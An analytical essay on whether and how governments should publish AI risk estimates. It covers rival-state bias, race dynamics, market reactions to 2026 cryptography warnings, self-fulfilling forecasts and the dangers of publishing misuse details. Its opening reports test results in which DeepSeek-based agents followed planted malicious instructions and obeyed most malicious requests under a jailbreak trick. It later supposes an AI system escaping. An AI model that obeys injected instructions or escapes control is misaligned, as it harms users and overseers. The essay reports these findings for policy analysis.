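A state that assesses another state's AI has an obvious interest in the result. In September 2025 the American centre, CAISI, published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside leading American ones. The White House had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models in its AI plan. CAISI found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

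In Crawford and Sobel's model, Lutnick's conclusion carries almost no information, since he would have wanted to draw it whatever the test results were. The percentages are more credible because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a laboratory in Paris or Beijing could rerun the tests and expose any cheating by CAISI. The remaining room for bias is in the choice of questions. For example, CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a test that an American model was unlikely to fail.

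CAISI reported weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but didn't estimate the probability that the models would cause a disaster. Nobody can rerun a forecast like a test, so a state assessing its rival has an especially strong reason to publish only its test results. People everywhere would also give more weight to an unexpected result, such as CAISI finding a Chinese model safer than its American competitors.

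### Writing the estimate together

States with opposite motives can partly cancel each other's bias by signing the same text. If one wants readers to believe a probability that is 0.05 too high, the other wants one that is 0.05 too low, and they settle halfway, the published figure is about right. Even without a figure, a sentence that both the United States and China accepted would include something that at least one of them would rather not say.

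A joint warning carries more weight than a single government's only when the signatories have different motives. Britain, the United States and three allies issued one in June, but they largely shared one point of view, so Beijing had little reason to treat it as five separate opinions.

A statement from a wider group is more credible but says less, because any member who can refuse to sign can also have a sentence removed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than double the number a year before. Its contributors can agree on counts like that, but the 2026 edition gave no probability of loss of control. A joint text may therefore resemble AISI's letter, firm about evidence and tentative about the future, but fewer people would question the motives behind it.

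Rival governments can also share facts privately. During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to China's ambassador, Xie Feng, in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). If one government privately reports that a particular system escaped on a particular day, the other can investigate. It also has a reason to believe the report, because sending it is somewhat embarrassing.

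### Do high estimates help agreement or feed a race?

Supporters of publishing high estimates argue that a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Opponents argue that a government that hears how powerful AI is becoming will want to build it first. A simple hypothetical game shows when each side is right.

Two rival states each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state that races also adds to the probability of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100 points.

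If racing wins a state 10 points or saves it from losing 10, whatever its rival does, and a catastrophe would lose each state 100, then a state gains from racing as long as the risk it adds is below 10 percent. If each racer adds 5 percent, both race and each expects to lose 10 points to catastrophe, although they would lose nothing if both held back. They need a treaty to escape this. If the estimate of the risk each adds rises to 9 percent, they still race, but each now expects to lose 18 points, so a treaty is worth more to both. At 12 percent, each would hold back even without a treaty. Up to this point, the people who want high estimates published are right.

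Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that AI is powerful. Suppose officials publish findings that raise the added risk of racing from 12 to 15 percent and also double the prize from 10 points to 20. The tipping point, below which states choose to race, moves to 20 percent. Two states that had been holding back start to race, although both now think racing is more dangerous than they did before.

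The states also have to believe the same estimate, because a warning that persuades only the more trusting side may not help them reach an agreement. If one accepts an estimate of 12 percent and the other dismisses it as propaganda and stays at 8, the first slows down while the second keeps going at full speed. American politicians fear this outcome. When the company heads called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi reported. Trump said the country was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

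The events of the autumn support both camps a little. Within two weeks of the executives' warnings, Washington and Beijing held their first AI dialogue. About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk overshadowed by competition. No one has shown that the warnings caused either the dialogue or the rejection, and none of the warnings was an official probability estimate.

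What an estimate measures probably matters more than how high it is. A high estimate of loss of control makes racing less attractive to everyone, because a system that nobody controls is no use to the country that built it. A high estimate of what AI can do for an attacker makes the same system look like a weapon worth having. AISI's letter contains both messages. The lack of methods for controlling AI is a reason for restraint, while AI's ability to complete ever longer cyber tasks could appeal to any defence ministry. An institute that wanted to encourage agreement could publish the two estimates separately, if it was willing to publish the second at all.

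Britain is better placed than the United States or China to send the first message, since few people suspect it of wanting to slow the others down in order to win. It is still biased, because it is known to want a G20 deal. The standards that AISI has promised before the Miami meeting on 14 and 15 December may influence other governments more than its letter, because American and Chinese officials can debate the details of a testing method without first agreeing on the chance of catastrophe.

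## How do markets react to official risk statements?

Investors can respond to a government's warning about AI within minutes, while other governments may take months. Part of investors' response is to the hazard itself. Suppose they think Bitcoin would become worthless if its cryptography were broken, and an official statement raises their estimate of the chance of a break from 5 to 15 percent. The price should then fall by about a tenth. If they think a break would only halve Bitcoin's value, the price should fall by about a twentieth.

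Investors also try to predict what the government will do. An AI company's shares might be worth £100 if the government left it alone and £60 if it restricted the company's models. If investors put the chance of restrictions at 10 percent, the shares should trade at 0.9 × £100 + 0.1 × £60, or £96. A grim official risk estimate might lead investors to raise that chance to 30 percent, and the price would drop to £88 even if nobody had become more worried about AI.

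Some investors will sell only because they expect others to. A trader who thinks a warning is overblown may still want to sell before the people who believe it do.

A fall in price can reflect all of these motives, so nobody can infer the probability of a disaster from it. Prices are an especially poor guide to extinction, because nobody would survive to profit from a correct bet on it. Some shares may even rise on bad news. Cybersecurity companies gain customers when people fear cyberattacks, and evidence that an AI model is dangerous may persuade investors that it is also powerful.

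### When traders lean on the official figure

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed what happens when people want both to be right and to match one another. Each trader in their model has some private research and also sees an official estimate. The research helps a trader to be right. The official estimate does too, but it also helps the trader to predict what others will do, because they have all seen it. Traders therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies:

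weight on the official estimate = α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the official estimate and β is the precision of a trader's own research, where precision means 1 divided by the average squared error. r, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much traders care about matching one another. If the estimate and the research are equally precise, a trader who only wants to be right (r = 0) gives each a weight of 50 percent. At r = 0.75, traders give the official estimate a weight of 80 percent, and any error in it pushes them all the same way.

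The table applies the formula to traders whose own research is typically 10 percentage points off, with r at 0.75.

| Typical error of the official estimate | Most accurate weight to give it | Weight traders give it | Traders' typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official estimate | – | – | 10 points |
| 5 points | 80% | 94% | 4.7 points |
| 10 points | 50% | 80% | 8.2 points |
| 20 points | 20% | 50% | 11.2 points |
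| 40 points | 6% | 20% | 11.3 points |

An official estimate that is typically 20 points off does more harm than publishing no estimate, although traders would benefit if they used it sensibly. If officials reduced their typical error from 40 points to 28, traders would become slightly less accurate, because they would rely more on the official figure.

Many people took this as an argument against openness, especially by central banks. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the result favours openness except in very special circumstances. In the model, a more precise official estimate does harm only if r is above 0.5 and traders' own research is more than eight times as precise as the estimate, which makes the typical official error at least 2.8 times as large as theirs. If officials are at least as accurate as the traders, publishing is always better than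 silence, however much traders want to match one another. Morris, Shin and Tong replied in *Social Value of Public Information*, calling the comment an important contribution and describing the original result as being about what could happen "in principle".

Whether Svensson's condition holds for AI depends on the subject. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, so it probably knows more than most investors about what those models can do, which under Svensson's condition is a reason to publish its findings. Employees of AI companies may know even more, but few investors have their information. Officials may know no more than anyone else about the chance of extinction, but investors' own estimates are also very poor, so an official estimate wouldn't obviously make them worse.

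The model measures only how accurate traders are, and leaves out the harm that sudden price swings do to people who have borrowed money or have to sell that week. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found in a broader set of models that the wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information, which makes the whole economy more volatile.

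### The volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes

In 1982, after signs of underground unrest, the US Geological Survey issued an official notice of volcanic hazard for Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. The notice was the lowest of three warning levels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*. No eruption followed.

According to a popular account, the notice ruined the town. *Geology 140*, a Sacramento State course page, describes tourists staying away, a local depression and a collapse in the housing market. It also mistakenly calls the notice a "watch", which was the next level up.

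*Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer, 1990) examined how the notices affected investment, recreational visits and people's perceptions of the risk. It found that visits were unaffected, but investment suffered and property owners perceived a loss in the market value of their homes. This difference makes sense because a skier is exposed to the hazard for only a weekend, while someone who buys a house bears the risk for years and also has to worry about what the next buyer will think.

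*The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts* (2021) covered a much longer period, examining house prices and business activity from 1974 to 2016 around three American volcanoes, including the one at Mammoth Lakes. The researchers used models that predict each period's prices from earlier prices and current and past alert levels. They used Steamboat Springs, a Colorado ski town without a volcano, for comparison. Alerts lowered predicted house prices. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, reported that the worst effects were in the Mammoth Lakes area in 1982–83 and 1991–97, while Mount St. Helens had no significant long-term loss. Justin Peers, one of the researchers, suggested that volcano tourism and the nearby city of Portland had helped the Mount St. Helens area.

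Comparison with another ski town can rule out a national recession or a bad year for skiing as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the volcano itself. In January 1983 a long swarm of earthquakes shook the valley, which buyers could feel without reading any official notice. Some of the loss that residents blamed on the Geological Survey would probably have happened even without the warning.

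Bernknopf and his co-authors recommended telling people how probable an event was over time, which they expected would prevent needless disturbance in the market. They did not conclude that the Survey should have kept quiet. A homebuyer who sees only a "notice" has to guess whether the chance of an eruption is 1 percent or 30 percent a year.

### Scheduled warnings from central banks

Central banks regularly warn about risks to the financial system, which gives researchers many cases to study. *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014) measured how stock markets reacted to more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over 14 years. The reports moved share prices, sometimes for a long time, but also tended to reduce market volatility. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm periods but a substantial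 effect during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

These results suggest that investors can respond calmly to regular official risk assessments, and that an improvised remark is most likely to cause trouble when people are already nervous. The comparison with AI isn't exact. A central bank's reports also hint at what it might do next, because it can lend to banks in trouble or make them hold more capital. An AI safety institute usually has no such powers, though its government does.

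### The cryptography warnings of 2026

Several official and corporate statements about AI reached nervous investors in late 2026. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which also protects much of the internet, to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. A powerful enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, so governments have been asking organisations to move to "post-quantum" cryptography that should withstand one.

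According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumours that AI was about to make encryption breakable were already circulating in late November. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, in a joint statement with two other American bodies, the NSA wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that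 cryptography.

Both statements can be true, because "significant" describes how serious a threat is, while "immediate and widespread" describes when it arrives and how many people it affects. A flaw that only a few governments could exploit, and only after 2028, would fit both. But the agencies did not give a probability or a date, or name an affected algorithm, so readers could not tell whether the agencies meant this kind of flaw. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

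Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades that day. On Thursday one of the eight chief executives, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He advised people to assume that elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. The Register, in an article that Tsai also quotes, reported that British cyber officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

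The standards agency NIST added a short statement late on Thursday. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. People relied on fragments of information instead. A respected programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves using ordinary computers, and the security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that the P-256 curve had been "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

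On Friday, Martin Shkreli, an investor with a large following on X, posted a false rumour that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem a quantum computer can. If that were true, ordinary computers could also break Bitcoin's cryptography. OpenAI denied it that evening, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), but Bitcoin's price kept falling.

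On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithm, and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. An unnamed American official told Caputo and colleagues that people didn't need to hoard food.

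### Why no single statement explains the fall

Bitcoin's price over these weeks doesn't follow any one announcement closely.

| Period | Bitcoin's price | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November to Tuesday 1 December | About $82,000 to $59,600 | −27% | Anthropic's paper came on 30 November, near the end |
| Tuesday's close to Thursday's low | $59,600 to $50,926 | −15% | The NSA's warning, the companies' statement and Prince's posts |
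| Thursday's low to Friday, 18:35 GMT | $50,926 to $49,581 | −3% | NIST's statement |
| Friday, 18:35 GMT, to early Saturday | $49,581 to $40,907 | −17% | The false rumour and OpenAI's denials |
| Three minutes after Saturday's joint statement | $43,300 to $44,700 | +3% | The companies' reassurance |

Bitcoin had lost more than a quarter of its value before the NSA published anything. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) cites an analyst who pointed to expected US interest rate rises, and adds that falling AI shares had driven investors out of risky assets. Both pressures continued after 2 December.

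The timing of the sharpest falls also makes it harder to attribute them simply to official warnings. Bitcoin was still above $59,000 on Wednesday, when the NSA's warning came out, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. It plunged on Thursday, after the companies had added their own statement late at night. It then lost about $8,700 between Friday afternoon and early Saturday, about as much as it had lost between Tuesday's close and Thursday's low, although no official had issued a new warning between the two falls.

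Borrowing probably made the fall steeper. Many crypto traders bet with borrowed money, and when prices drop too far, exchanges automatically close their positions, regardless of what the traders think of the NSA's warning. These forced sales lower prices further. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) put them at more than $2.2 billion in 24 hours.

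Even so, fear about cryptography clearly played a part. If interest rates had been the only cause, most cryptocurrencies should have fallen together. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000 as AI threat to encryption sends investors into* (2026) reported sharp rises in several that traders regarded as safe from quantum computers. Zcash gained about 30 percent in a day, although its post-quantum products were still in development. Buyers may have cared less about whether Zcash was safe than about whether other buyers would think so, much as in Morris and Shin's model.

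Investors also disagreed about whether the warnings concerned Bitcoin. Cameron Winklevoss, who co-founded a crypto exchange, pointed out that Bitcoin uses a different curve from P-256. With no official list of affected algorithms, nobody could tell whether this mattered. A Bernstein analyst quoted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) called the price a prediction market on whether Bitcoin's developers would upgrade before quantum computers arrived. That depends on how quickly the developers act as well as on the hazard, and their last upgrade took three years.

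Saturday's reassurance had little effect. By mid-afternoon Bitcoin was back near $43,200, slightly below its price before the statement. Investors may have doubted the two companies because both had an obvious interest in calming the market, or they may have still wanted to know which algorithms were affected.

### Shares in AI companies

Bitcoin is an unusual asset, so its fall is weak evidence of how an official estimate of AI catastrophe would affect AI companies. The standard way to measure such an effect is an event study. Researchers estimate how a share would have moved on a given day without the news, usually from how it normally moves with the rest of the market, and attribute the difference from its actual movement to the news. This works well when there are many surprises and they arrive one at a time. Official statements about AI risk are few and tend to arrive together. Downing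 Street published the AI Security Institute's letter on 30 November, the same day that Anthropic published its attack on post-quantum cryptography, so an event study of AI shares that day could not easily separate the effects of the two.

There is related evidence from bond markets. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They suggest that investors may have lowered their growth forecasts or come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Because those outcomes include both human extinction and an age of plenty, and both should raise yields, a government couldn't tell from yields alone whether bond investors had become more afraid of AI.

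### Release rules for market-moving statistics

Governments already publish figures that move markets, under strict rules. The American rules for the main economic indicators date from a 1985 directive. Agencies announce release dates in advance and give the figures to everyone at the same time, at 8:30 in the morning for the monthly jobs report. The president sees them early through his economic advisers. Under the original directive, other executive branch officials had to wait an hour after the release to comment publicly.

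The ban on early comment exists because even a hint can move prices. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the release of a strong jobs report, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. He gave no figures, but traders guessed that he had seen good ones, and bond yields rose.

Britain's Office for National Statistics went further, and in July 2017 it stopped showing ministers and their advisers its figures up to 24 hours before release. This protects statisticians as well as traders, since a minister who hasn't seen a figure can't ask for a change or prepare a speech that draws attention away from it.

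These rules would suit a forecast that an AI institute updated every few months. Investors would know when to expect it, no trader would get it early, and its release on the usual day would not itself alarm anyone. In November, by contrast, Prime Minister Burnham's office released the institute's letter with his own proposals attached, so investors learned of the evidence and the policy at the same time.

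Rules for scheduled releases work badly for sudden discoveries. Officials can't hold back an urgent warning until the next scheduled date, and investors can infer from an unscheduled release that something serious has happened before they read it. Publishing at a weekend gives people time to read the warning before stock exchanges open, but cryptocurrencies trade around the clock.

A government also can't limit early access to a discovery it didn't make. Government statisticians compile the unemployment rate, but researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before any official did. Other companies received briefings later, and a rule on comments by ministers wouldn't have stopped Prince from posting about his briefing.

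Stock market rules on inside information are a closer match. In Britain and the EU, a listed company that learns something likely to move its share price must normally publish it as soon as possible. It may delay for a legitimate reason, but only while it can keep the information secret and the delay doesn't mislead the public. People who know the information may not trade on it. Under the same principle, officials would have had to publish more once Prince revealed that there was a secret.

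Full facts about cryptography, though, could help attackers as well as investors. A hostile government would learn where to look from the name of an algorithm alone. Officials could have given a probability that someone would be able to forge a Bitcoin payment by the end of 2027, or said plainly that they didn't know. Attackers would have learned less from either statement than from a technical description, and investors would have had better information than Shkreli's posts.

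## Can publishing an estimate change the risk itself?

For many AI risks, an official warning could change the chance of the harm. If ministers read that an AI-enabled attack on hospitals has a 10 percent chance of happening and pay for better defences, the chance falls and the published figure becomes too high. The chance rises if a criminal reads the same figure and decides that hospitals are a good target. By contrast, an official warning about a flaw in Bitcoin's cryptography can move the price, but it can't create or remove the flaw.

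### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the biblical example of Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh, after which its people repented and the city survived. Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described how a bank can fail because enough depositors believe a false rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money.

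Businesses and governments, unlike earthquakes, respond to forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that at least one public forecast can always come true even after people react to it, provided that the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year for election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

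Suppose the risk of an attack is 10 percent if nobody reacts, and publishing a probability p prompts enough precautions to reduce it to:

risk = 10% × (1 − 5p)

Suppose the risk is 10 percent without precautions, and publishing an estimate p leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by a fraction 5p. If an institute publishes 10 percent, the risk falls to 5 percent, half the published figure. If it publishes 5 percent, people take fewer precautions and the risk is 7.5 percent. The published figure matches the resulting risk only when p = 0.1 × (1 − 5p), which gives a p of about 6.7 percent.

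The table compares this with a case in which publication attracts attackers, so the minus sign becomes a plus. In that case, 20 percent is the only published estimate that turns out to be correct.

| Published probability | Risk if readers take precautions | Risk if publication attracts attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

An institute that didn't know the formula could find the 6.7 percent by trial and error. It could publish 10 percent, observe a risk of 5 percent, publish that, observe 7.5 percent, and so on through 6.25 and 6.9 percent, halving its error each time. If people reacted twice as strongly, this method would fail. Publishing 10 percent would cut the risk to zero, publishing zero would bring it back to 10 percent, and the institute would alternate between the two forever, never reaching 5 percent, the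 one figure that would come true. A similar limit applies to AI models that influence the data they learn from. In the 2020 paper that began the study of this problem, called performative prediction, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if the data don't react too strongly to the model.

Sometimes no published estimate can be accurate. Suppose the government pays for defences only if the estimate is at least 7 percent, and the defences cut the risk from 10 percent to 3 percent. Any estimate below 7 percent is then too low, because the risk stays at 10 percent, and any estimate of 7 percent or more is too high, because the risk falls to 3 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow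 class of data.

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can overcome the problem of such jumps by choosing its forecast partly at random. In this example, an institute could publish 7 percent three times out of seven and 6.99 percent the other four times. The average risk would be (3 × 3% + 4 × 10%) ÷ 7, or 7 percent, which closely matches the average forecast. But the random choice would also determine whether the country gets its defences, which ministers are unlikely to accept.

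### The most accurate figure may not be the safest

Some forecasters hope to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. In the worked example, publishing 6.7 percent is accurate, but publishing 10 percent lowers the risk to 5 percent. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths are about 67,000 with the accurate figure and 50,000 with the inaccurate one. By this reasoning, the institute should publish 20 percent, because that would eliminate the risk.

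Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, or predicting the world as it is, and steering, or pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. An institute that published 6.7 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.062 (lower is better). It would get its best expected score, 0.039, by publishing 17.5 percent, which would push the true risk down to 1.25 percent. That forecast would be 14 times too high, but it would score better because the event would be so unlikely and therefore easier to predict.

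Exaggeration works only while people believe it. Once readers discounted the institute's numbers, people would take fewer precautions and take the next warning less seriously, though it might concern something worse.

Nobody has measured how strongly people would react to an official estimate of AI risk, and the reaction may be small. If precautions were only a tenth as strong as in the example, publishing an estimate of 10 percent would reduce the risk to 9.5 percent. Experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ a hundredfold, so for now ignorance of the risk is a much larger source of error than a half-point change caused by publishing the estimate.

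### "If no further action is taken"

An institute can avoid the puzzle by publishing a conditional forecast. "If no further action is taken, the chance of an attack is 10 percent" can be correct even if the government reads it, acts, and reduces the risk to 5 percent. The institute can also publish a second figure for the risk with new precautions. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel for both. For AI weapons and cyberattacks, the panel gave 21 percent without new precautions and 12 percent with cost-effective safeguards, so it estimated that the safeguards would reduce the risk by 9 percentage points.

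The drawback is that a successful warning can't be scored for accuracy. If the government acts and no attack comes, the defences may have worked, or the risk may always have been tiny. Levmore credits the economist Alex Tabarrok with treating self-negating predictions as a political problem. Voters see the cost of a precaution but not the disaster it prevented, so a politician who heeds a good warning can look wasteful.

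Scoring only the forecasts whose condition was met doesn't solve this, because governments don't choose at random which warnings to act on. Suppose an institute gives 100 threats a 10 percent chance each if no further action is taken. The true chance is 16 percent for half of them and 4 percent for the other half, so the average is right. If ministers can tell which threats are worse and act on those 50, the institute can score only the other 50. About two of them will happen instead of the five it forecast, and its critics will call it alarmist.

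The condition can also be unclear. Companies patch software and police arrest hackers every week, so "no further action" is never strictly true. A forecaster can score the estimate only if the institute names the action, such as a law requiring safety tests before release, and the deadline for it to take effect.

### What a misuse estimate could tell an attacker

Officials' main reason for secrecy is that attackers read what governments publish. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were simple to make. Al-Qaeda began a weapons programme the next month. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William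 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

The former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to a different source, a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's programme also failed. It began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, its first scientist never obtained a dangerous strain, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. If Zawahiri's letter is accurate, though, public alarm gave a terrorist group an idea, and the claim that the weapons were easy to make is what caught his attention. The evidence would have supported an estimate that a small group would probably fail, and such an estimate might have put him off.

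The parts of a misuse estimate differ in how much they would help an attacker:

| Part of the estimate | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|
| The overall chance of a serious AI-enabled attack within two years | Very little |
| Separate chances of success against water, power and hospitals | Which target officials consider weakest |
| The AI model that officials expect attackers to use | Which tool to try |
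| The step at which most attackers fail | What kind of help to look for |
| The flaw, or the name of an affected algorithm | Where to search |
| The date by which defenders expect to fix it | How much time is left |

Comparisons between targets can do harm even without technical detail, because attackers switch to easier targets. The terrorists who bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the US embassy in Jakarta and found it too well protected.

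The same details can also help defenders. Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* that a government should release general information when its own side can find and fix weaknesses faster than terrorists can exploit them. Researchers once used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past US border checks by making their prints harder to read. Terrorists could have worked this out from the same data. But the researchers also found a remedy, scanning more fingers when the prints were poor, and the border programme was adopting a version of it.

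Publishing known weaknesses can also pressure companies that don't pay the full cost of an attack. After an attack, the owner of a chemical plant would pay to repair it, but probably not for years of medical care for the neighbours. Public reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

*Protecting Sensitive Information* argues for more restraint, through self-discipline rather than heavy restrictions on speech. It warns that published risk assessments can identify weak points in infrastructure, and that analysts who imagine creative attacks may be doing work terrorists would otherwise have to do themselves. AI strengthens this argument. Shapiro and Siegel assumed that society had far more analysts than any terrorist group, but an attacker with a capable AI agent may need fewer analysts. Defenders have the same agents,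 though, and nobody knows which side gains more.

AI companies already decide case by case how much to publish about the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses that do affect cryptography in use, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

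An institute could therefore publish the overall probability of an attack and keep the sensitive details secret. But outsiders couldn't check the reasoning, which for rare events is most of what they can use to judge the estimate. A committee of outside experts with security clearances could examine the details, although the public would have to trust the committee.

### Alarms that people stop heeding

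In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the risk of terrorism. Its five levels ran from green ("low") to red ("severe"). In their 2007 study *Color Bind*, the Stanford political scientists Shapiro and Cohen examined why the scale failed.

From its start until mid-2007, the US terrorism alert level never fell below yellow ("elevated"), and officials raised it to orange ("high") eight times. None of those alerts ended with the police breaking up a terrorist cell. The scale combined the probability of an attack with its severity, and the founding directive didn't specify what evidence justified each colour. In polls taken in 2003, 73 percent of Americans could name the current level, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the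 first orange alert but took no such unusual measures for later ones.

Shapiro and Cohen explain the decline with Bayes' rule:

P(attack, given an alert) = P(attack) × P(alert, given an attack) ÷ P(alert)

Suppose people think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack in any month, and that officials would issue an alert before 80 percent of attacks. If they also think officials issue alerts in 5 percent of months without an attack, an alert should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 14 percent. If they think the figure is 30 percent, an alert should raise their estimate to only 2.6 percent, and a mayor has much less reason to pay for overtime.

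An alert that scares off attackers has the same effect on trust as a false alarm, because the public sees a warning and then no attack. People will therefore trust later alerts less unless officials can prove that the earlier one worked, and politicians have a motive to claim that an alert worked when it didn't.

By August 2004, during a presidential campaign, 40 percent of Americans also thought that officials raised the threat level at least partly for political reasons. They had some grounds to think so, because in February 2003 the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it again, without reaching red, when the Iraq war began. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later said that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level and that his department had sometimes replied, "For that?" A separate study found that President Bush's approval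 rating rose by almost three points after major terrorism warnings, even allowing for the economy and other events. This shows that an incumbent could benefit from a warning, though it doesn't prove that anyone timed one to help Bush.

According to Security Debrief, a government task force later found, at best, public indifference to the system and, at worst, a "disturbing lack of public confidence" in it. In 2011 the government replaced it with a system for specific alerts. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began.

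This record counts more against vague alarms than against published probabilities. Nobody could check whether an orange alert was right, and it rarely came with advice on what to do. Officials can score a forecast that has a defined event and a deadline, and they can revise it from 6 to 4 percent without declaring an emergency over. But people can learn to ignore a probability too, especially if it stays near 5 percent for ten years and nothing happens.

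Official warnings about AI are currently more like the colours. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported that agencies from Britain, the United States and three allies issued a warning in June about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which said "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not say how many months, or how to tell whether the attacks had arrived. If most businesses notice nothing by next summer, the agencies may find it harder to persuade people to take their next warning seriously, even if the defences they called for prevented the attacks.

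### L'Aquila: the danger of reassurance

For months in early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, a national commission of experts met there to assess the danger. Six days later, a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

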